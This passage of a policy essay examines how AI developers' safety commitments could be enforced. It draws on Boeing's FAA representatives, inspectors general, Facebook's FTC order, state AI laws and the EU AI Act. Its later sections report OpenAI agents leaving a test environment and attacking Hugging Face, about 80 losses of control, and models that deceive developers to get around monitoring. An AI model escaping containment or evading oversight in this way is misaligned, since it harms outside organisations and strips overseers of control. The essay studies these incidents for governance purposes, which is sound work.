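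The directors could also have started with a milder penalty, such as delaying the next release. Employees would have been less likely to threaten to resign over that than over the loss of their chief executive.

The case against a procedure is that notice would have warned Altman while he could still block his removal. Altman and Brockman held two of the six votes, so if one of the other four directors had sided with them, the board would have tied three to three. Sutskever, who voted to remove Altman, had at one point told him that he supported removing Toner, after she published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Thirty days' notice might have given Altman time to persuade one director or press another to leave.

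It is also unclear what would have counted as a cure. Altman could have sent the missing safety records within a day, but no document would have restored the directors' trust. To tell whether he had become more candid, they would have needed information from people who did not depend on him.

Murati and Sutskever both wanted Altman back, which is the hardest fact for supporters of a procedure to explain. They knew the allegations better than almost anyone, and they still put the company's survival first. Employees who had seen less of the evidence would probably have been harder to persuade, however well the board documented its case.

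A procedure started in 2022 would probably have made a successful dismissal only somewhat more likely. It had a much better chance of leaving Altman in his job but making him give the directors reliable information. A procedure started in November 2023 would have come too late for that, because the independent directors no longer trusted his answers and Sutskever expected him to block any inquiry he learned about.

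To make its board's strongest power usable, a company would need to protect the directors during a dispute. It could bar changes to the board while a case was open, unless the independent directors agreed, and give them direct access to the safety panel's records. It could also agree in advance with its main computing supplier that service would continue for six months after any change of chief executive. The supplier could still hire the company's staff unless the agreement also restricted recruitment, and employees would have good reason to object to such a limit on where they could work.

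## Evidence from other organisations on enforcers drawn from inside

An internal enforcer usually knows the organisation well but also depends on it. Someone who has worked at a company for years knows which tests people tend to rush, who really ran them and where to find the results. An outside inspector might need months to learn this. Colleagues may also tell an internal enforcer things they would never write to a regulator, and managers can share trade secrets without fearing a leak.

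The drawback is that the people an internal enforcer checks often control the enforcer's appointment, pay, promotion and access to meetings. This can influence the enforcer even if nobody makes a threat. An employee who blocks an executive's release in March may need that executive's support for a promotion in June. Friendship can have a similar effect, because people find it hard to believe that a colleague they respect has done something wrong.

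AI companies have too short a record to show which of these effects usually dominates. Boeing, the US government, large public companies and Facebook have all relied on insiders to enforce rules, but gave them very different protections.

### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

The FAA must approve the design of every new airliner and confirm that each finished plane is safe to fly. It delegates much of this work to the manufacturers' own employees, as Congress has allowed since the 1920s. The delegated share on large airliners has routinely exceeded 90% for decades, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* (2022).

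The FAA used to appoint individual Boeing engineers as its representatives, and they dealt directly with a contact at the agency. In 2009 the FAA gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets the company choose and manage these representatives itself. They approve designs, witness tests and inspect planes. They must do this work independently of Boeing, but Boeing pays them, and some also do ordinary engineering work for the company.

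The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the new system put more distance between the representatives and the FAA. Boeing managers and advisers relayed the representatives' questions to the FAA, partly to save the agency's time. In 2019 an FAA office with 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, oversaw about 1,500 representatives. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems recalled that engineers once knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The engineer thought that check no longer existed.

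### Pressure and the fear of reporting it

Boeing and the FAA have asked the representatives several times whether managers interfere with their work.

| Year | Who asked | Who answered | Reported pressure, interference or a lack of independence | Worried about retaliation for reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | More than 520 representatives | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | 60% of about 1,000 | 40.1% | 37.1% |
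| 2021 | The FAA | 32 of about 1,400 | 35% | No comparable figure |
| 2022 | Integrity Lab, a firm Boeing hired | 71% of about 1,000 | 13.9% | 24.1% |

A whistleblower gave the 2016 results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Of the representatives who reported pressure, 80% had experienced it more than once. When the committee asked Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, about the survey, he stressed that 97% understood how to report undue pressure, but knowing how to report it does little to help a representative who expects to suffer for doing so.

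The 2021 figure is much weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only 32 interviews. Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reported that 35% of employees in an FAA survey had raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence. Aviación al Día's *FAA probing whether Boeing employees being pressured* (2021) adds that this was 11 of the 32 people interviewed. Even if the FAA had chosen those 32 at random, the true share could have been anywhere between about 20% and 50%.

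Reported interference fell by about two thirds between 2019 and 2022. Some of the fall may be due to a change in method, since an outside firm ran the later survey and worked with the FAA on new questions. Fear of retaliation fell by only about a third. One plausible reason is that a company can train its managers to stop pressuring representatives within a year or two, but representatives need to see several colleagues raise concerns safely before they believe that speaking up is safe. Boeing's safety chief told Aviation Week that the company had not done enough to tell representatives what happened after somebody raised a concern.

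### What Boeing's representatives did not pass on

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a new flight-control system called MCAS pushed the nose down after receiving faulty data from a single sensor. The House committee's Democratic staff investigated for 18 months and found several cases where a representative knew something important about the plane that the FAA did not.

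In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing employees had worried that calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing later told the committee that the team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS, but the committee pointed out that Boeing had left out the rest of the meeting record, which limited the name to internal use.

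In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble keeping the plane in trim, another representative asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the concern, made minor adjustments and concluded that no requirement had really been violated. Nobody told the FAA. Several representatives also knew that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a result the pilot judged catastrophic. They did not share this with the FAA either, and no rule specifically required them to.

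The report's evidence suggests that the rules contributed to these failures at least as much as pressure from managers did. One representative asked about repeated activation, but colleagues explained the concern away. Those who knew about the ten-second delay could stay silent without breaking any rule. A braver or better-paid representative might have done the same. The committee believes the FAA might have acted differently if it had known. That is likely but can't be proved, because FAA engineers could also have accepted Boeing's explanations.

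An insider can also take concerns to the top of an organisation without getting it to act. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, urged the head of the programme in the summer of 2018 to pause production because exhausted staff and late parts were making the work unsafe. He remembers being told that the military, where he would have stopped work in such conditions, "is not a profit-making organization". He retired that August. On February 19, 2019, after the first crash, he wrote to every member of the board, and none replied before the second crash less than three weeks later.

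The committee found no evidence that the production problems caused either crash, but the directors could not have known that when Pierson's letter arrived. He had detailed knowledge but no official role, so the board was free to ignore him. A rule requiring one named director to answer such a letter within, say, ten days would have given his warning a better chance of being acted on.

### Boeing's reforms and how well they worked

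Boeing's board created a permanent committee on aerospace safety in 2019. In 2021 the company took administration of the representatives' unit away from the engineers who design its planes, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise representatives with concerns. Congress also passed a reform law, enacted on December 27, 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The FAA now assigns every representative at Boeing a contact at the agency, so a representative with concerns no longer has to go through a manager.

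The same law required an independent review by a panel of experts, who read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and conducted over 250 interviews. The panel's conclusions were published in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and whom to lay off first.

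A reform can leave the old dependence in place. At Boeing, some engineers had little contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. The ordinary supervisors who influenced representatives' pay and careers also took part in the yearly audits of the representatives' work for the FAA. Managers could end up investigating safety reports from within their own chain of command. Many employees doubted that the company's reporting portal was anonymous and preferred to tell their manager, and the panel could not establish whether anyone recorded those concerns.

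Boeing gave the panel no measurements showing whether the changes protecting representatives were working. The panel relied mainly on interviews and existing surveys, so it could not measure how much retaliation remained. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) nevertheless accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

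Executives' pay had changed less than the company's structure. The FAA's panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of the 2022 annual bonus. An executive deciding whether to delay a plane would have had much more to gain from the other 96%.

The most direct comparison between insiders and outsiders began in September 2025, when the FAA let Boeing's representatives issue some of the final certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 planes, on alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. After eight months the FAA had seen comparable findings on production quality from both groups, and it restored Boeing's authority over all 737 MAX and 787 planes from July 20, 2026.

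This comparison is encouraging evidence that insiders can do such work properly. It is far more informative than a survey because both groups took planes from the same factories under similar conditions. But the FAA's announcement gives no defect counts, and Boeing's representatives knew that the agency was watching and that the company's authority depended on the outcome. They may be less strict after several years without such a comparison.

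Final inspection also has fairly definite standards, whereas the representatives' worst failures on the 737 MAX involved a new system whose danger was disputed. The FAA seems to treat these kinds of work differently. When it approved the smaller 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, it said it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other new or safety-critical features. An AI developer could similarly have its own staff check whether each required test took place and have outsiders judge whether an unfamiliar capability is dangerous.

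### Inspectors general and the limits of legal protection

Inspectors general investigate waste, misconduct and failures of oversight from inside American government departments. Congress gave them strong protections in the Inspector General Act of 1978. At the largest departments, the president appoints them and the Senate confirms them. The department head supervises them only in a general way and, with narrow exceptions, cannot stop an audit or investigation.

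The act also gives inspectors general a right to see their department's records and a separate line in its budget. They report to Congress twice a year. The head of the department can attach comments to a report but cannot rewrite or withhold it.

The Transportation Department's inspector general, who exposed how the FAA had handled missed inspections at Southwest, has continued to examine the agency. The Spokesman-Review's *Government watchdog urges FAA to address Boeing Max engine issue* describes a dispute over an engine safety feature on the 737 MAX that twice filled planes with smoke in 2023. FAA accident investigators wanted airlines to change their takeoff procedures until a permanent repair was ready, but another FAA team, which made the final decision, rejected the change.

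The inspector general found that the FAA had followed its policy but had not addressed all of its own investigators' concerns. It could find this because it could examine a decision even when officials had followed every proper step, and because it did not work for the officials who had made the decision. The FAA agreed to the recommendations, but the inspector general could not order changes, and its investigation started only after the dispute.

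The protection against dismissal is the weakest. A president can remove an inspector general for almost any reason, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice. In 2022 Congress also required the notice to include detailed reasons specific to the case. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, with immediate effect and without notifying Congress first.

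Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that the president could give proper notice and remove them again 30 days later.

Requiring notice and reasons slows a dismissal and makes it more embarrassing. This can deter someone who wants to avoid a public dispute, but offers little protection against someone who doesn't mind one. A company that adopted this rule for its own enforcer would need to add a penalty for breaking it. For example, it could keep any release the enforcer had blocked on hold for 60 days after a dismissal and let the enforcer's deputy continue the case, so that an executive would gain much less by dismissing the enforcer.

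### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Boards of directors are supposed to supervise chief executives, but chief executives often influence who joins the board. Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen examined the consequences in *Co-opted Boards* (2014). They measured co-option, the share of directors at large American public companies who had joined after the current chief executive took office.

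As co-option rose, chief executives became less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. Their pay rose without depending more closely on results, and their companies invested more. One would expect these patterns if the newer directors supervised less strictly.

The usual measure of a board's independence is the share of directors who have no job at the company or other close ties to it. Coles and colleagues found that a narrower measure, which counts only independent directors who joined before the chief executive took office, predicted supervision better. On a ten-member board with eight independent directors, five of whom joined under the current chief executive, the usual measure would be 80% and the narrower one 30%.

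Long-serving chief executives naturally have more co-opted directors, and they may have lasted because they were good at the job, so the researchers accounted for length of service. Other differences between these companies are still hard to rule out, such as a powerful founder who influences both the board's membership and its decisions.

The measure also records when directors joined rather than who chose them, so a director whom a hostile shareholder forced onto the board last year would count as co-opted. The results suggest that a chief executive's influence over appointments weakens supervision, but they cannot show how well a director chosen by a regulator or an outside trust would do. They also give a reason to distrust the word "independent" on its own. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who oversaw the review of Altman's dismissal at OpenAI, had no jobs at the company, but they joined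 its board years after he became chief executive.

### Facebook's privacy committee

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, tried to remove that influence at Facebook. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated an earlier privacy order. The new order also required the board to have an independent privacy committee. An independent nominating committee would choose the privacy committee's members, and the FTC announced that only a supermajority of the board could dismiss them.

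The FTC also required Facebook to appoint compliance officers to run its privacy programme. Only the privacy committee could remove them, so Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, could not dismiss them himself. Zuckerberg and the officers each had to certify regularly that the company was complying, and a false certification could lead to civil or criminal penalties. An outside assessor, whom the FTC could approve or remove, would examine the programme and report to the committee every quarter.

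Together these rules came closer to a full set of protections than any known at an AI company. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook, by then part of Meta, had not fully complied with the order. It also alleged that the company had misled parents about whom their children could contact in its Messenger Kids app, and had given some app developers access to users' private data after promising to stop. The FTC proposed to ban the company from profiting from data about users under 18. Meta disputed the allegations and challenged the proceedings in court.

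The case counts less against the committee than it first appears to. A court approved the settlement only in April 2020. According to the FTC, the Messenger Kids problem lasted from 2017 to 2019 and the developers' access ended in mid-2020, so the committee had little or no chance to prevent either. The FTC's more relevant allegation was that the outside assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the new privacy programme, and that these posed a substantial risk to the public.

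The committee may have noticed the same gaps and pressed the company to close them. Or it may have accepted managers' assurances that everything was in order. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the committee did not have to publish its disagreements with management. The FTC learned of the gaps from an assessor who had a duty to report them.

### Proposals for internal audit at AI companies

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that AI companies should adopt internal audit, a familiar practice in other industries. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk management works. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee, instead of to the managers whose work they examine. Schuett proposes that they could also receive reports from whistleblowers.

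For instance, an auditor might discover that a team had marked a safety test as complete after running only half of it, and could report this to the directors without a manager's permission. Schuett acknowledges that audits slow a company down, that senior managers may win the auditors over, and that auditors can find only the problems they have the skill to recognise. The last limitation is serious because experts still disagree about how to test a model.

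In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) place internal audit within a larger structure headed by a board committee, as in the EU's code of practice. A chief risk officer advises and challenges the senior managers responsible for each risk but makes no risk decisions. Internal and external auditors both test the system. Campos and colleagues warn that without regular independent checks, risk management can quickly become "purely performative".

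Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does not fit this division, because the officer both approves releases and handles complaints about them. Anthropic could move closer to it by leaving release decisions with the officer and giving investigations to an auditor who reports to the board. The framework offers no data on how much separating these jobs improves safety. It draws on common practice in finance, aviation and nuclear power. Long use is some evidence that a practice is workable, but Boeing had safety failures despite a formal separation of roles.

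Campos and colleagues also suggest that a body outside the board, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, can play a similar role to a risk committee. It would need similar information and powers to do so. A trust that normally sees a Risk Report after the executives have approved it is in a weaker position than a committee that can demand the underlying test results.

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, considers a committee that would advise on or decide ethical questions. It sets out the choices a company must make about the board's responsibilities, legal form, membership, decision-making and resources, including whether the board's decisions are binding. The paper is a useful checklist, but there are too few cases to test which combination works best. Google dissolved one outside council in 2019, about a week after announcing it,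 amid protests over its membership.

The Boeing evidence suggests two additions to these proposals. Directors should have to answer an auditor's warning by a set date, because Pierson's letters show that getting a warning to the board is not enough. The audit committee should also set the chief auditor's pay without a recommendation from the executives under audit. Coles and colleagues' results suggest that reporting to this committee will protect the auditor less than it appears to if the chief executive chose most of its members.

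### Which protections have evidence behind them

These cases most clearly support a duty to report outside the company. Boeing's representatives had information that the FAA needed but no specific obligation to share it. The FTC learned about weaknesses at Facebook from an assessor who had such an obligation. An AI developer could list the events that its enforcer must always report, such as a failed safety test or a dispute over whether a commitment applies, even when managers have a convincing explanation. Without such a list, the enforcer has to decide each time whether a problem is serious enough to justify upsetting colleagues.

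Direct access to records is almost as well supported, but it works only alongside that duty. Inspectors general could not have second-guessed the FAA's decisions without seeing its documents, and OpenAI's directors struggled in 2023 partly because they depended on managers for information. At Boeing, however, some representatives had seen the worrying simulator result, and this made no difference. Access should also include the right to talk to junior staff alone, since a manager's summary may leave out what the enforcer needs to know.

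The best evidence for outside appointment is statistical and indirect. Coles and colleagues' findings justify keeping the chief executive out of choosing enforcers, but do not show who should choose them instead. Facebook's independent nominating committee is a sensible model, but nobody has properly evaluated it. Comparing the FAA's old and new systems at Boeing also requires caution, because when the company took over appointments, it also gained control over how representatives communicated with the agency. Either change could have made the representatives less effective.

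Restrictions on dismissal have a mixed record. The removal of the inspectors general shows that any such restriction needs a quick and effective remedy. It does not show that a stricter rule, allowing dismissal only for serious misconduct or incapacity, would fail, because the inspectors general had only a right to notice and reasons. A strict rule can also protect an incompetent enforcer. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes an engineer whose work began to worry the FAA in 1997 but who remained its representative until the start of 2001. A company could reduce this problem by appointing the enforcer for a single fixed term of perhaps five years, so that the enforcer would also not need to please anyone to win reappointment.

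Of these protections, a separate budget has the least evidence of its own. Inspectors general have one, but they have all their other protections too, so nobody can tell how much the budget contributes. It probably matters most for technical work, because an enforcer who cannot pay for a test must rely on the team that wants to release the model. The expert panel's findings at Boeing suggest that the enforcer's own pay deserves at least as much attention. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would have less to lose by delaying a model if the board set the officer's salary, bonus and shares and made none of them depend on release dates.

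## Enforcement from outside the company

A chief executive can influence the pay and promotion of an internal enforcer, but not those of a state attorney general. However, no American law required an AI developer to keep the promises in its safety framework until California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026.

### How California turns a promise into a duty

The law's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must address, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and uses outside assessors. The law sets almost no minimum standards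 for these subjects, so each company largely writes its own duties.

One of the ten subjects is internal governance, meaning how the company makes sure it carries out the rest. If a developer described a cure period there, following it would become a legal duty too. For example, a developer might promise to repair any breach within thirty days and to send unfinished cases to a board committee. If it then skipped a promised test, missed the deadline and never told the committee, the attorney general could allege three violations instead of one. Legal enforcement would strengthen the committee's position, but it would also give the company's lawyers a reason to keep the procedure out of the framework.

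The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its framework, fails to publish or submit a required document, fails to report a serious incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

California's Senate Bill 53 contains no right to cure, whereas Texas and Colorado require their attorneys general to give companies time to fix some violations. A developer that breaks its framework in California has broken the law even if it fixes the problem the next day. It can argue that the quick fix made the violation less severe, and the attorney general may decide not to sue. The law also excuses a false statement made in good faith if it was reasonable in the circumstances. This defence does not cover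 breaking the framework, so an honest mistake in carrying out a test can still be a violation.

The legislature softened the bill shortly before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. They also dropped the requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models they use internally. Developers instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

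The state must learn that a company has broken its framework before it can enforce it. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the role of any outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework. A developer that had skipped a promised test would therefore have to either omit the test from the summary, which a careful reader might notice, or falsely claim to have run it, which would be a second violation. The law gives the state no routine right to inspect the underlying records.

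*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while government bodies check their claims. It recommends that California improve its ability to evaluate models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. At present, the government's part of this arrangement is much less developed than the companies' part.

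### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it to be more like California's law. From January 1, 2027, large developers will have to publish a safety framework and follow it. They will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. The act gives developers no chance to cure a first violation, but it caps the penalty at $1 million, rising to $3 million for each later violation. Even $3 million is small compared with the $100 million that the developer in the earlier hypothetical example gained by skipping a test.

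Illinois enacted its own law, Senate Bill 315, in July 2026. It requires an independent audit every year starting in 2028, while California only requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties. An auditor who could compare the framework with the company's records might find a skipped test that no employee had reported. How often auditors catch such lapses will depend on which records they can demand and whether the company can replace an auditor it finds too strict. The first audits are more than a year away, so nobody can yet judge how well they work.

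The European Union can impose much larger fines. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the market. Article 101 of the act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

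Article 93 of the act also lets the AI Office start a "structured dialogue" with a company before requiring it to act. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. This process is closer to the waivers lenders negotiate than to the fixed cure periods in Texas and Colorado, because the company has no right to it and the Commission can insist on better terms.

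European developers also had something like a general cure period. The Commission told signatories of its code of practice that, for the first year, it would treat incomplete compliance as good faith and work with them to fix it. That leniency ended when its enforcement powers began. A signatory that now breaks its own framework does not automatically violate the act, since the code is only one way to show compliance, but the breach gives the AI Office an obvious starting point for questions.

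### Attempts to displace the state laws

Federal action could end these state duties. In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but did not pass it, according to Mondaq's *Charting The Future Of AI Governance*. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The FRONTIER Act could also limit what states may require, depending on its final text.

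California lets AI developers meet at least one duty, incident reporting, by following a federal rule instead of the state's. The state's Office of Emergency Services must first accept the federal rule, which has to be equivalent to California's or stricter. This spares developers duplicate paperwork, and California can still enforce the duty because a developer that chooses the federal rule and fails to meet it also violates state law.

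A lawsuit over a different California law, Assembly Bill 2013, may pose a more immediate threat. The law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, argues that this is unconstitutionally compelled speech. A lower court refused to suspend the law, and the company appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear a broad ruling could also undermine Senate Bill 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law.

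The appeal depends largely on how strictly the judges review the requirement. SpaceXAI wants strict scrutiny, which few disclosure laws would survive. The lower court used an intermediate test, under which the state must show a valid interest in the information, and California wants a more lenient one. If the company won on the broadest ground, the duty to publish a framework would be at serious risk of being struck down. The duty to comply with a framework might survive, because it regulates conduct rather than speech, and courts can strike out one part of Senate Bill 53 and keep the rest. But a developer that no longer had to publish its framework could keep it private, and outsiders would then find it hard to tell when the developer had broken it.

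### California's case against OpenAI

The most important attempt to enforce safety promises from outside is a California lawsuit against OpenAI. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. The case grew out of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, and does not name Senate Bill 53 among its main claims.

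The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues largely that OpenAI did not do what it told people it did. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain them. The state alleges that OpenAI instead removed safeguards from its experimental models, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is the kind of breach an internal enforcer should catch.

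OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That admission helps the state show that the monitoring was inadequate, as its complaint alleges. To show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, the state still has to match specific statements to what the company was doing when it made them.

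A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people, such as a polluting factory. California argues that unsafe testing of AI models similarly puts outsiders at risk and, according to IBTimes UK, that it could do them more harm than the tests are worth to society. OpenAI could respond that the tests are how it discovers dangerous behaviour before release. The state would answer that it objects to the missing safeguards, not to testing.

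Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it gained unfairly, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the orders would require monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. OpenAI reported roughly 80 losses of control. If the court counted each as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. It could be much higher if the court counted each misleading statement, or each customer who received one, as a violation.

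OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he lists the company's steps since July, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. Anthropic and Meta have also found that their own systems broke into places they should not have, which makes the risk look less like one company's failing but doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI's assurances were misleading.

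The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI responded to the investigation. The state subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

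The case is at an early stage. The following Sunday, Bonta repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI had disregarded red flags, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No formal answer from the company or court ruling has been reported since.

### Why the state turned to older laws

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the July attack did not meet Senate Bill 53's threshold for reporting. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody is known to have been hurt in the attack. The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident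 that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

A company can violate its framework in an incident that falls below that threshold. To win a case based on such a violation, though, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke a definite promise, and the loose wording in parts of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* would make this harder. The Unfair Competition Law also covers blog posts, product pages and statements to customers, where companies tend to describe their safety work more confidently.

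| | Senate Bill 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state has to show | The developer broke its framework, missed a required report or misled people about its risks or compliance | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Conduct that harms a community or many people |
| Money | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus the return of unfair gains | The main aim is to end the harm |
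| Orders to change conduct | The penalty section provides none | An injunction | An order to abate the nuisance |

The orders probably matter most to the state. A $1 million fine would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size, but an order to monitor every test would change its daily work, and a court could punish the company for disobeying. A judge can also tailor an order to the problem by specifying what the company must fix and by when, as a good cure provision would.

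California can still use Senate Bill 53 even though it sued under older laws. The bill's duties add to those under other laws, and the state can treat a violation of one statute as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. If evidence from the lawsuit showed that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework, the attorney general could add that to the case.

Other states have also turned to laws that predate frontier AI. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, point out that the attorneys general did not wait for federal rules. Consumer laws are useful here because a state can use them against almost any misleading promise. But they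 punish a company for what it told people, so a developer that promised nothing about its testing would be harder to accuse of deception.

In August, OpenAI called for a stronger Senate Bill 53, asking California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls this a surprising reversal because the company had opposed state legislation in 2024. The amendment would close much of the gap that the July attack exposed. It would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the company has both commercial and safety reasons to support it.

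### What METR could establish by invitation

An attorney general can demand evidence but may lack the expertise to interpret it, while an outside evaluator often has the expertise but cannot demand the evidence. In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or how it trained the models.

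The reason a risk is low matters because a company keeps improving its models. A more capable model may still be safe if good safeguards keep the risk low, but if weak capabilities keep it low, each new model reduces the margin of safety. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Three weeks later, Anthropic indicated in a stock market filing that its AI should count as dramatically accelerating AI research. That threshold is different from the ability to cause a catastrophe, but the filing makes it harder to rely on the argument that risk is low because capabilities are limited.

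METR saw some examples that Anthropic withheld from the published report, and they led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably, with no way to tell. This is good evidence that access to unpublished material matters. It also reflects well on Anthropic that it showed a critic unflattering material and that the criticism became public.

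An invited reviewer can test an argument, point out missing evidence and refuse to endorse a conclusion. It can also describe practices across the industry. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a reviewer cannot be sure it has seen the worst examples, because the company decides what to share. If METR suspected that a monitoring log was missing, it could ask for the log and report publicly if the company refused, but it could not search for the log itself.

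METR also cannot require a correction. Anthropic could accept every criticism, publish the next Risk Report with the same weaknesses, and face only another unfavourable review. A developer could make such reviews more effective by promising in its framework to answer each criticism within thirty days and to say which changes it will make. If that framework were the one California enforces, failing to answer would violate the law.

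California's experience suggests that legal power does not guarantee better information. The state says it got little from OpenAI's responses to its subpoenas, while METR saw unpublished evidence because Anthropic agreed to show it. The comparison is loose because the companies and the purposes of the inquiries differed. Still, a company has good reason to be more open with a reviewer whose approval it values than with an official who may sue it. California can still ask a court to enforce a subpoena, an option METR lacks if a company stops cooperating.

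### Protection for employees who go to the authorities

Both kinds of outsider need to know what to ask for, and employees can tell them. Under Senate Bill 53, a frontier developer may not retaliate against employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a problem to the attorney general or a federal authority. These reports can cover the same kinds of problem as reports through the anonymous internal channel, but the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the problem exists, while the internal channel requires only good faith. The developer also cannot use a contract or internal policy to prevent reports to the authorities.

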